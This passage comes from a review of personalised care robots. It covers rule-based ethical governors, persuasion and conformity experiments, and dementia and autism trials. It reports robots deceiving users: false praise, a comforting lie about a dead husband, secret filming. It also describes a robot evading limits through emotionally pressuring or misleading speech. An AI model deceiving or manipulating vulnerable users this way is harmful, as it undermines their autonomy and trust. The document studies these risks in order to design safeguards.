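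The robot's own measurements may not reveal any of this. Suppose a rehabilitation robot learns to skip the exercises a patient dislikes. The patient finishes more sessions and seems happier with the robot, so the adaptation looks like a success even if recovery has stalled. Andriella and colleagues argue that outside researchers therefore need to measure things like independence and retained skills over time. They accept that there is little direct evidence so far for one of the risks they list, that personalised robots dehumanise people by treating them as profiles to optimise.

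They recommend that designers ask whether a robot needs to personalise at all, guard against people trusting it too much, let users and carers override it, check its user models for bias, and agree on who is responsible if it causes harm. Their example is a robot that gives memory training to older people with mild cognitive impairment. It adapts only the difficulty of the exercises, the frequency of reminders and the style of encouragement, and it avoids emotional persuasion. The user can pick a different exercise or switch the adaptation off, and a therapist regularly inspects what the robot has inferred.

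One suggestion for keeping a robot from treating its guesses as settled is to have it occasionally try something new or ask whether an old assumption still holds. But surprises can distress some autistic children, so their robots may have to introduce changes gradually, with help from a carer or clinician.

The advice is least specific where a user's needs and preferences conflict, as when a person with diabetes wants a lot of ice lollies. Andriella and colleagues propose that experts, users and ethicists decide such cases together in advance. Engineers would then have to build the decision into the robot so that no value profile could override it.

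### Removing actions before weighing values

The simplest way to do this is to have the robot choose in two steps. It first removes every action that the rules forbid in the current situation. It then scores the remaining actions with the user's weights and takes the highest-scoring one. The value profile affects only the second step. A rule can also require an action, which amounts to forbidding all the others.

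In the earlier example of a missed tablet, the robot logged the missed dose for a user who gave autonomy a weight of 0.8. It ranked another reminder second and a report to staff last. If a rule says the robot may not only log a missed dose of a high-risk medicine such as insulin, the robot removes that option and reminds this user again. The rule changes nothing for the user who put wellbeing first, because the robot was already going to tell the staff.

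Removing the logging action protects users under every possible set of weights. Lowering its wellbeing score would not, because a user who gave wellbeing a weight of 0 would cancel the penalty, however large it was.

One rule is not enough, though, because the robot could keep reminding the user. If each further reminder lowered the autonomy score by 0.1, as in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, the robot would remind the autonomy-minded user eight times before reporting scored higher, which is far too slow for insulin. The designers could limit the robot to two reminders. After the second, reporting would be the only action left, and the user's weights would no longer affect what the robot does.

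Ramanayake and Nallur's own software gives no such guarantee, because a practitioner who disagreed with the reporting rule might have allowed some of their robots to log missed insulin.

### Rules with exceptions

A limit that makes sense in most situations may be harmful in a few, so engineers need a way to write exceptions. Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns, for this purpose. Each rule has a default duty followed by "unless" clauses, and later clauses take priority over earlier ones. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a robot that opens the curtains when its user asks. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why. If the user is also highly distressed, it opens them after all.

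De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. Its patients have diabetes and follow a strict diet and exercise programme. One rule applies during training, whenever the patient is not exercising:

- By default, the robot waits one minute and shows the next exercise.
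- Unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them.
- Unless it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks on its screen how they want to continue.
- Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

When a patient is resting after a full set, the robot allows a minute's break and then starts the next exercise. If a patient stops after six repetitions out of ten, the robot encourages them and, if that doesn't help, asks whether they would like a longer rest or a drink of water. If the patient has done too few repetitions, has already had encouragement and is in pain, the robot suspends the session and calls the nurse.

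This works less well for other patients in pain. In the version De Sanctis and colleagues programmed, an exception applies only if all the exceptions before it are also true. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the last true exception, even if earlier ones are false. The table compares the two readings.

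| Patient who has stopped exercising | All earlier exceptions must be true | Last true exception applies |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, no pain | Next exercise after a minute | Next exercise after a minute |
| Too few repetitions, no pain, not yet encouraged | Encouragement | Encouragement |
| Too few repetitions, in pain, already encouraged | Nurse | Nurse |
| Too few repetitions, in pain, not yet encouraged | Encouragement | Nurse |
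| Full set, in pain | Next exercise after a minute | Nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot would not call a nurse for someone who only lacked motivation. They would leave severe physical problems to other parts of the robot's software. But a sore knee may not count as severe, and the robot should not have to urge the patient on before it takes the pain seriously. The second reading is safer here. A nurse who read the rule in plain English would probably assume that the robot already worked that way.

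### Correcting the robot while it runs

The full set of nine includes rules on who may see a patient's data, when the robot may wake someone for a meal, and what it does if a patient asks for food between meals. Some rules adapt to the patient. For example, the robot closes the door before training if the patient cares about privacy, and it does not encourage a tired patient who has asked to exercise in silence.

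De Sanctis and colleagues also recorded which principles each rule supports and which it undermines. Under the rule on food, the robot explains why the patient has to wait. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead brings an approved snack and informs the nurse. The researchers acknowledge that refusing food reduces the patient's autonomy and dignity to some extent. An adult who is refused a biscuit might feel that loss keenly, and the value profile does not affect this rule.

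The rules run in a separate piece of software that works in a loop:

1. It turns sensor readings into conditions. For example, it counts a room as too warm at 26°C or above.
2. It checks the conditions against the rules and works out what the robot must do, if anything.
3. It translates that duty into tasks, which the robot carries out in place of whatever it had planned.
4. It checks again when a condition changes.

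Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, experts can replace them while the robot is running. However, this loop often acts only after a condition has become true. That is fine for a door left open, but not for a message to a patient's daughter, which the robot can't take back once it is sent.

To check the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four computer science academics who had published on SLEEC rules. They generally found the rules correct and suggested improvements. For instance, one proposed the rule about tired patients, and another refined it. They disagreed about whether withholding data unless the patient consents protects autonomy or just follows the law. No patients or nurses took part, so the interviews cannot show whether people in a rehabilitation centre would accept the rules.

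In the main test, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and fed them to the software through a small wheeled robot, without using its sensors. The software chose the expected action every time. The whole process added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, too little for a patient to notice. With much larger rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but care robots are unlikely to need that many.

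The researchers worked out the expected actions from the software's own rules, so a perfect score here shows only that the software followed those rules, not that the rules were good. Showing the next exercise to a patient in pain who had finished a full set would have counted as correct.

They also tried the training rule on a real humanoid robot called ARI, which displayed exercises and asked the user how to continue. That version did not yet handle time limits, so it left out the minute's rest. The demonstration showed that the software can control a real robot, but it was not a trial with patients.

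### Ethical governors

SLEEC enforcement is the same kind of system as Ramanayake and Nallur's ethical governor. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) traces the idea of such a governor to Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who designed one to keep autonomous weapons within the laws of war.

In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the design for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen a person's face so that carers misread their feelings, and the robot is meant to protect the dignity of both. This governor watches the two people talk and can intervene in several ways, whereas the military one could only permit or withhold fire. Under its six rules, which come mostly from clinical manuals, the robot intervenes if the patient yells, swears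 repeatedly, interrupts, stays silent for too long or leaves the chair early, or if anyone is at risk. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that the robot could put the patient's safety before its other duties.

Five of these six rules concern only the patient's behaviour. A carer who shouted at the patient would break none of them unless the robot recognised a safety risk, which is odd for a system meant to protect both people's dignity. This imbalance probably comes from the manuals, which tell professionals how to handle difficult patients. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes a later evaluation in which people aged 60 or over watched videos of the robot and commented on its responses. Some of them might have been less tolerant if the robot had interrupted them in person.

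*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, by Chen, Arkin and colleagues, takes another approach because people do not agree on a single moral theory. The robot watches an older person practise sorting pills and must decide whether to give an honest assessment or false encouragement. It can draw on any of five theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and the ethics of care, or on the opinions of ordinary adults. The researchers built the robot's store of cases from an online survey of 100 people and usable answers from 22 ethics experts.

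The robot uses one theory at a time, which a person must select beforehand. It classifies the user's performance as acceptable or poor and their mood as calm or frustrated, which gives four possible situations. The survey answers for each situation give every action a probability, and the robot picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the published example, a calm user who is performing acceptably makes a mistake, and the robot, using its utilitarian cases, hides the error with a happy gesture.

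The random choice is hard to defend. Suppose 60% of respondents favoured false encouragement in some situation. The robot would then deceive the user six times out of ten and otherwise tell the truth, although perhaps none of the respondents wanted that mixture. The user also could not learn when to believe it. De Sanctis and colleagues' robot always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so a patient or nurse can predict its behaviour and object to it.

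The two designs could work together. A fixed rule could first forbid false praise whenever a pill is in the wrong compartment, and the surveys could then guide how the robot tells the user about the mistake. Chen and colleagues had planned tests with users but not yet run them, so nobody yet knew whether older people would find any of the robot's choices acceptable.

### Who writes the rules and how they conflict

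Whoever writes the rules decides which parts of a user's life the value profile can affect. Calinescu and colleagues would involve ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users in writing them. They would abandon a robot if these people could not agree on its rules, and they count that as a good outcome. Their main example is ALMI, a home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta and calls for help in an emergency. Its designers worked out these two uses with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

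Even carefully written rules can conflict. One ALMI rule requires the robot to call for emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if the user is lying on the floor, but forbids the call for four minutes if the user does not agree to it. If a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, the robot must call within the next two minutes but is forbidden to call for the next three.

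Software that tries out possible sequences of events found this conflict automatically. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves time to call after the alarm. They also describe giving the smoke alarm priority while the robot is running. The second option seems better, since nobody should lie in a smoky room for even a minute because of a rule about consent.

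The fall rule had a worse fault, which was that the robot could call for help only if the person agreed. An unconscious person can't agree, so the robot would never have called for the people who most needed help. The revised rule forbids a call only if the person responds and refuses. To follow it, the robot needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers. If the person refuses, the robot must wait a minute, after which it may call but doesn't have to. The rule therefore doesn't settle the case of Louis, the poker player who falls every week. Most people in Draper and Sorell's focus groups thought his robot should eventually call whatever he said.

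Some tools compare rules in pairs, while *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes one that examines the whole set. It can detect rules that conflict or repeat each other, and sets that block something the robot should do or allow something it should not. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model to help experts understand and repair the conflicts. Tools can find conflicts and repetitions from the rules alone, but the other two checks require people to list in advance what the robot must avoid and what it must still be able to do. If nobody lists an unreported missed dose as a harm, no tool will warn that the rules permit it.

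Adapting to the user creates new conflicts. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that monitors a patient's vital signs outdoors. If the patient narrows their consent during monitoring, the system gets stuck because it must stop tracking them but must also continue, since monitoring is one of its goals. Designers therefore need to decide beforehand what happens when a user changes their mind mid-task, and in most cases the new refusal should take priority.

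### What sensors miss

A robot can apply a rule reliably only if it can tell when the rule applies. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* notes that the original weapons governor relied on the assumption that the machine could identify its targets accurately. Care robots face a less dramatic version of this problem. Shim and Arkin admit that a pressure sensor in a chair may indicate that a patient has left when they have only shifted position, so their robot waits before it reacts. They also say that the robot cannot easily detect subtle changes in what a person says. Silence is hard to interpret too, because Parkinson's disease can weaken the voice of someone who is happy to talk.

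Errors add up when a rule has several conditions. Under De Sanctis and colleagues' training rule, the robot calls the nurse if it detects that the patient has stopped, has done too few repetitions and is in pain. If it got each condition right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right about 86% of the time. Words like "distressed" make this harder, since two nurses might disagree about whether a patient is distressed enough for the curtain rule to apply.

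Designers can choose which way a robot errs. If the robot cannot tell whether a missed dose was insulin, it could treat the dose as high-risk and remind the resident or tell the staff. But too much caution also causes problems. Staff who get a false alarm every night will start to ignore the alarms, and residents lose privacy with each one.

### Rules about actions and robots that talk

All these systems control a short list of named actions, such as alerting a nurse or closing a door, but free conversation isn't limited to such a list. Under the training rule, "encourage the user" is a single action, but a language model could carry it out by saying "Two more and you can rest" or "Your daughter will be so disappointed if you stop". Both would satisfy the rule, although the second puts emotional pressure on the patient.

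A robot can also get round a limit through what it says. A robot that cannot hide a missed dose from the staff might still tell Ruth, the care-home resident, that the nurse is very busy tonight, which could discourage her from asking for help. If Ruth has withdrawn her consent to sharing data, a rule can stop the evening summary to her daughter Helen. But the robot might still mention Ruth's visitors when Helen rings to chat, unless the software recognises the remark as personal information.

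Andriella and colleagues would restrict emotional appeals and persuasive guidance unless users or other key people explicitly allow them. A second language model could check each sentence for these before the robot speaks. This would probably catch many bad replies, but the checker has to interpret tone and context, so it can make mistakes, and nobody can test every possible conversation in advance as they can test nine rules. Harm, such as dependence on the robot, may also build up over months of remarks that are each acceptable.

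For actions other than speech, the older approach still works. The language model can propose messaging Helen or changing a reminder, and a separate layer of fixed rules can block the action. Designers can also confine the conversation to a task like memory training, where it is easier to specify what the robot may ask, infer and say. That limit suits a therapy robot, but a lonely person may want a companion because it will talk about anything.

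## Laboratory experiments on how robots influence beliefs and choices

A companion robot that can talk about anything can also recommend, argue and disagree, so it may change the very choices it is meant to adapt to. Researchers have tested how strongly robots influence people, mostly in sessions of a few minutes with healthy volunteers. In some experiments, people hear a robot's opinion and can then change their own answer. In others, they read about a robot that pressures or deceives someone else and judge its behaviour.

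### Two robots discuss pictures of human values

*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), a Ghent University study, is the closest test of whether a robot gains influence by seeming to understand human values. Seventeen students and researchers sat, one at a time, between two Furhat robots, humanoid heads with projected faces. They looked at 21 sets of pictures, each set representing a value, and chose which of two words described the set better. People in an earlier online survey had found both words about equally suitable, so there was no right answer. After the participant chose, each robot announced its own choice, and the participant could keep or change theirs.

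The robots also described some pictures, and one robot was "value-aware" only in how it described them. When shown a picture of a parent hugging a child, the value-aware robot said that the picture made it think of parenthood and that it was wonderful to have someone taking care of you. The other robot said that it liked the pastel colours. Neither had information about the participant's values, so the value-aware robot mentioned values without adapting to the participant's. Even so, 14 of the 17 participants correctly identified it at the end.

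The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

Participants changed their answers in almost a quarter of the trials in which both robots disagreed with them, and they also took longer to decide. The value-aware robot had no clear advantage over the other one, but this was a weak test of its influence. There were only two words to choose from, so whenever the value-aware robot alone disagreed with participants, they had the other robot as an ally. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, a single dissenter from the group made people much less likely to go along with it. The participants in Ghent also seem to have labelled the first seven sets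 before either robot had described a picture.

Participants did rate the value-aware robot as more loyal (4.29 against 3.82 out of 6), and they looked at it more while it described a picture. A reputation for loyalty might matter more after six months than after 20 minutes. The sample was also so small that a few easily swayed people could account for most of the 15 changes.

### Children and groups of robots

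The best-known early finding is that children conform to robots but adults do not. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated Asch's experiment, in which people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is usually obvious, but in 12 of the 18 trials everyone else in the group gives the same wrong answer first. The researchers had 20 adults answer alone, 20 with three people who were secretly working for the researchers, and 20 with three NAO robots. The adults made more mistakes when the other people gave wrong answers, but not when the robots did.

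The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. The children answered correctly 87% of the time alone and 75% with the robots, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Children Are Susceptible to Robot Peer Pressure, Study Suggests*. When the robots were wrong and a child also made a mistake, the child gave the robots' answer 74% of the time. The children's accuracy did not fall when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

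The experiment had no group of children with human peers, so it cannot show whether robots sway a child more or less than classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots and treated them as fellow participants. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility, but point out that robots usually belong to someone and may pass on that person's or organisation's influence. A care-home robot similarly arrives with the backing of the staff.

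Other experiments have had mixed results on whether adults resist a robot's influence. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) contrasts a study by Brandstetter and colleagues, who found no significant conformity to robots, with one by Salomons and colleagues, who did find it. The type of task probably matters. Adults in the line test could check the length of a line by looking at it, but Ruth, the care-home resident with early dementia, cannot easily check whether she took her tablet this morning, so she has more reason to accept a robot's word.

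Later experiments with children have mostly used different tasks, so they extend the 2018 finding more than they replicate it. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 pupils aged 9 to 14 played a miming game in groups of four, led by a NAO robot. The robot mimed two of the four actions oddly, for example flying like a gliding plane when most children would flap their arms. Pupils used the odd versions in 21.5% of trials before seeing the robot do so and in 43.8% afterwards, so the robot influenced them, but they still usually kept to their own version.

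The children also influenced one another. When the first child to move copied the robot, about 71% of the others did the same, and when the first child ignored it, most of the others ignored it too. Testing children one at a time could miss this kind of influence, where a robot persuades one confident child and the rest follow. These pupils had been learning to program the robot at school, which may have made them less impressed by it.

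Experiments on whether children trust a robot that makes mistakes have had mixed results. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot*, Li and Yow (2024) showed 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 either a robot or an adult who named familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The younger children were then more willing to learn new words from an inaccurate adult than from an inaccurate robot. By contrast, PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* reports an experiment by Stower and colleagues in which children preferred the robot, though they saw it only in online videos.

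Older children may be harder to convince than adults. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, they trusted their partners less than both younger children and adults did, and became more sceptical after errors. However, an apology for a mistake prolonged their trust in a robot, but not in a human. Developers can make a robot apologise every time without making it more accurate, so its apologies could preserve unwarranted trust.

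### Teenagers and a robot that argues

In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), a Furhat robot argued for its answers, unlike the robots in the line test, which only stated theirs. The participants were 40 Swedish high-school students, and the questions were about electric circuits, which they had studied in class. For each of eight true-or-false questions, the student gave an answer, heard the robot's answer and four arguments for it, and then gave a final answer. The robot was right about six questions and wrong about two.

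The students initially disagreed with the robot 139 times and switched to its answer in 117 of those cases. They switched in 83 of the 94 disagreements (88%) in which the robot was right, and may have learned something from it. But they also switched in 34 of the 45 disagreements (76%) in which it was wrong. The researchers found no significant difference between the two rates after controlling for factors such as question difficulty. Stronger students were no less likely to switch, and students who used language models more often were more likely to do so.

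On four of the questions, the researchers also varied how certain the robot seemed by changing its wording, voice and facial expressions. Students who disagreed with it changed their answer 94.4% of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it seemed neutral and 71.4% when it seemed unsure. A robot should therefore express its uncertainty, although most students still followed it when it seemed unsure.

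The same researchers tried a single, longer argument in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026). Twenty-two students, with an average age of 16.5, each worked through a geometry problem with a robot. All of them had found evidence for the right solution, that one angle was twice another, but the robot insisted that the angle was four times as large. Three students accepted the robot's answer at once, 11 accepted it after a debate and eight did not accept it.

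One of the two experimenters in the room secretly chose the robot's lines from a prepared script, and the robot kept challenging each student until the student agreed or it ran out of arguments. Some students may have agreed just to end the conversation. If so, there is less reason to worry that the robot changed their beliefs, but this possibility is also why a robot shouldn't treat a "yes" after the fifth reminder like an immediate one.

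People may not notice how much a robot influences them. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a robot tried 36 times to persuade adults to divide resources differently, and they complied 22 times (61%). One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but said it wasn't persuasive because the interaction felt "too robot-like". A manufacturer that only asks users whether they feel pressured could easily miss this influence.

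### Overruling a patient who refuses medicine

In an online experiment published in 2023, 524 adults, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, judged a story set in 2035. A patient with a physical illness and no cognitive impairment refuses an unpleasant medicine. Lena, who is either a human nurse or a nursing robot, explains the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either respects the refusal or says that the patient will have to take the medicine. This gave eight versions of the story, and each person read one. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, combining the human and robot versions.

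| Rating of Lena | Respected the refusal | Overruled it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

People found it more acceptable for Lena to respect the patient's refusal, but rated Lena as slightly more competent and trustworthy for overruling it. They found the robot's behaviour about as acceptable as the human nurse's. They held the robot less responsible than the human nurse (3.30 against 4.44), which leaves open who should answer for the decision. In this story, Lena only spoke to the patient. In earlier studies by Laakasuo and colleagues, where the nurse or robot medicated the patient by force, people judged the robot more harshly than the human.

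Whether Lena described benefits or harms made no general difference to the ratings, except for trustworthiness. When she described benefits, she scored 5.54 for trustworthiness if she overruled the patient and 5.01 if she respected the refusal. When she described harms, the two scores were about the same. The effect was small, and the ratings measured what onlookers thought of Lena. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to take a medicine, so the results cannot show which message would persuade a patient.

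These ratings would be a poor guide for a company deciding how its robot should behave. A company that tried only to make its robot seem trustworthy might have it talk cheerfully about health benefits and then overrule the patient. Most of the raters were in good health, and only 11.5% had ever needed care at home. Someone who refuses a tablet every week because it makes her sick might find Lena much less trustworthy for overruling her.

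### Judging different kinds of deception

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested how people react to the three kinds of deception that Danaher distinguishes. They analysed the answers of 498 adults who took part online, each of whom read one of these stories:

- A home robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon. It knows that he died about three years ago.
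- A cleaning robot in a holiday home secretly films a guest called Alex.
- A robot in a shop complains that it will be sore after carrying a couch, although it cannot feel anything. Its colleague Anita tells it to stop and asks someone else to help her.

Participants judged the secret filming the most deceptive and approved of it least, and often thought someone besides the robot had also been deceptive. They found the other two stories about equally deceptive, but generally approved of the lie to Maria and disapproved of the complaint about soreness. People therefore seem to consider the reason for a deception as well as how misleading it is.

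This supports a ban on secret recording, but it doesn't show that people accept robots' lies in general or object whenever a robot expresses feelings. Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the circumstances. The lie spared a widow fresh grief, whereas the shop robot's complaint got it out of work. People might well have approved of the shop robot and not the lie if the lie had kept Maria from ringing her doctor and the shop robot had only said that it was glad to see Anita. Maria's own view is also missing, because everyone who judged the lie knew that her husband was dead.

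### From a short session to daily dependence

Ruth differs from these volunteers in ways that could make a robot's influence stronger or weaker. Unlike a student who disagrees with a robot for ten minutes and then goes home, Ruth lives with hers and may rely on it for company and reminders, so she has more reason to avoid an argument. But over months she would also have time to notice its mistakes, and its novelty would wear off. A short experiment cannot measure how these effects balance out.

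It would also be wrong to assume that Ruth would respond like the children in the line test. She may have trouble remembering this morning, but she has decades of experience with people who want something from her. The adults in Vollmer and colleagues' study were aged 18 to 69, with an average age of about 31, and none of the experiments in which people could change their answers focused on adults with dementia. Such experiments would be hard to run ethically, because researchers who mislead participants usually explain the trick afterwards, and someone who forgets the explanation might keep the false belief.

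The experiments reveal risks better than they measure them. If healthy 17-year-olds accept a robot's false claims about a subject they have studied, a developer cannot assume that frailer users will catch its errors. But the developer cannot use the 76% figure to estimate how often Ruth would be misled. The written scenarios are even less useful for predicting her behaviour, although they can help predict which practices would anger the public.

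### Learning from choices the robot has influenced

Any of these kinds of influence would make it harder for a robot to learn a user's values accurately from behaviour. Vollmer and colleagues warned in 2018 that a learning system might misinterpret data it had gathered itself. This risk is especially high for a value profile, because the robot may have influenced the choices it learns from.

Suppose Ruth's robot asks each evening whether to send her daughter Helen a summary of the day. If the robot only asked the question, Ruth would say no on 60% of evenings. But it first says, "Helen would love to hear about your day," which turns a quarter of her refusals into agreement. She now says yes on 40% + 15% = 55% of evenings, so the robot concludes that she usually wants to send the summary.

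If the robot had instead begun with "You might like to tell Helen yourself", and this had changed a quarter of her yeses to noes, she would have said no on 60% + 10% = 70% of evenings. The same woman would get opposite profiles depending on how the robot introduced the question. Collecting more answers would only make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion. It might then stop asking and send the summary by default, so her answers could no longer show the mistake.

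The size of the error depends on how often the robot's encouraging remark changes Ruth's refusal to a yes. If it changes a share *s* of her refusals, she says yes on a proportion 0.4 + 0.6*s* of evenings. This is more than half when *s* exceeds one sixth, or about 17%. At 3%, roughly the rate in Ghent when only the value-aware robot disagreed, she would say yes on about 42% of evenings and the profile would still be right. At 76%, the rate at which the Swedish students accepted wrong answers, she would say yes on about 86%. Nobody knows the rate for someone like Ruth, and it probably varies with the subject and how tired she is.

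The simplest precaution is for the robot to ask before it offers an opinion, and to record what it said beforehand and how many times it asked. It could also word the question neutrally on some evenings and compare the answers with those from other evenings. If Ruth says yes on 40% of the neutral evenings and 55% of the others, the robot should base her profile on the neutral evenings. Neutral wording doesn't remove the influence of months of earlier conversations, so a staff member should sometimes ask her when the robot is out of the room.

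Robots that coach people need a different approach because they are meant to change what their users do. A stroke patient who finishes her exercises after two rounds of encouragement may be grateful for the push. The robot should record that she finished them after encouragement, not that she values exercise above rest. Otherwise it may treat the fact that its encouragement worked as permission to push harder.

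A robot's influence is hardest to detect in children, because they may have had no settled view before the robot arrived to compare with what they say now. If a child has talked to a robot every day since she was five, her answer to a neutral question at eight will still draw partly on what it has told her. Limiting the subjects on which the robot may take sides is more important for children, because nobody can correct for its influence afterwards.

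## Clinical trials in dementia care and autism therapy

A robot can influence its user in a ten-minute session without doing them any lasting good. Clinical researchers test for lasting benefit with randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides whether a person gets the robot or something else. The main trials in dementia care and autism therapy have tested whether people do better with a robot than without one, not whether they do better when the robot adapts to them than when it doesn't.

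### Paro switched on and switched off

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested Paro, the robot seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They assigned each home to one treatment so that residents would not encounter another group's treatment. In nine homes, 138 residents got Paro. In ten others, 140 residents got the same seal as a soft toy, with its robotic features disabled. The remaining 137 residents had their usual care. Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed over the seal with the same short introduction, left, and collected it 15 minutes later.

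The researchers filmed residents before and during some sessions and timed how long they looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or seemed agitated. They reported effect sizes (the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of scores) and treated 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large.

The working Paro robot held residents' gaze much better than the switched-off one (effect size 0.61) and got them to talk a little more (0.29), but it had no significant advantage in mood or agitation. Residents with Paro showed slightly more pleasure (0.20) and slightly less agitation (0.12) than those receiving usual care.

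The switched-off seal makes it possible to separate the benefit of having a soft object and a visitor who brings it from the benefit of Paro's movement, sound and response to touch. The figures below are in points on the video measures.

| Benefit over usual care | Paro in total | From the toy and the visit | Added by switching it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pleasure | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Less agitation | 3.33 | 2.05 | 1.28 |

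On these estimates, lifelike behaviour accounts for about 70% of the extra pleasure but less than 40% of the calming. However, none of the four partial figures is statistically significant. Switching the seal on could have changed agitation by between −1.66 and 4.21 points, so lifelike behaviour might contribute nothing or explain the whole benefit. The trial therefore does not prove that a toy calms people as well as a robot does.

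The toy's own benefit is also doubtful. Residents who had it spent significantly less time with a neutral expression than those in usual care, by 3.58 points, but the two groups already differed by 3.64 points on this measure before anyone received a toy. Moyle and colleagues suggest that a home with little money could use a soft toy instead of Paro. That is reasonable advice, especially for anyone who objects that robot pets deceive people, though the evidence that the toy helps is thin.

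Care staff also rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks, and these ratings did not differ between the groups. The calming effect may have ended with the session. But the ratings were poor evidence, because many staff did not fill in the forms, and the published changes in agitation cover only 209 of the 415 residents.

### Agitation, mood and loneliness across trials

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, pooled 12 studies and found that robots reduced agitation, with an effect size of 0.36. They also found less anxiety, but that result came from only two studies with 102 participants. Depression, quality of life, cognitive function and neuropsychiatric symptoms (a broad score for disturbances of mood and behaviour) did not improve significantly.

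A year later, Kim and Jeon (2026) found almost the opposite in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*. They reviewed 34 papers on trials with older people and children, covering 2,476 participants in all. Only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly (0.44); agitation did not.

The disagreement about agitation is smaller than it sounds, because Kim and Jeon's estimate of 0.32 is close to Fan and colleagues' 0.36. Kim and Jeon pooled only four trials and used a stricter method, which multiplies the margin of error by about 1.6 for so few trials, so their confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.71. The usual method would have given a significant result, with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.56, but the stricter method is better for four trials. Robots probably calm people with dementia a little on average, but the evidence doesn't rule out no effect.

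The result for neuropsychiatric symptoms is weaker. Kim and Jeon repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different trial each time, and the effect stopped being significant in five. They also calculated the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. For agitation, this range was −0.26 to 0.89, so a care home that buys a robot could see a large benefit, no benefit or slightly worse agitation. The ranges for all seven outcomes included zero. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

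The effect of robots on mood depends on what researchers measure. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, a review of earlier reviews, cites a pooled analysis by Ong and colleagues in which robots improved positive mood (effect size 0.43) but had almost no effect on depression (0.05). A resident may enjoy a robot's visit and still be depressed.

The figures for loneliness look better, but most of them come from weak studies. *Wired for companionship* pools 19 studies of older adults and finds a reduction in loneliness of 0.59. Only eight had a control group, and without one, researchers cannot separate the robot's effect from that of the study's visits and interviews. The eight controlled studies gave an even larger average reduction, 0.88, but the margin of error ranged from a very large effect to roughly none. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled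 social robots for facilitating social interactions in patients with dementia*, still call the evidence on whether these robots help patients to socialise "inconsistent and fragmented".

### A month at home with an autistic child

Autism researchers have done more to make their robots adapt. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (2018), Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues put a tabletop robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month. Each day, the child, a caregiver and the robot spent half an hour on a story and games. In one game, the child built a rocket on a screen and then had to explain to the caregiver how to build the same one. The robot raised the difficulty when a child got more than 75% of answers right, lowered it below 25%, and otherwise kept it the same.

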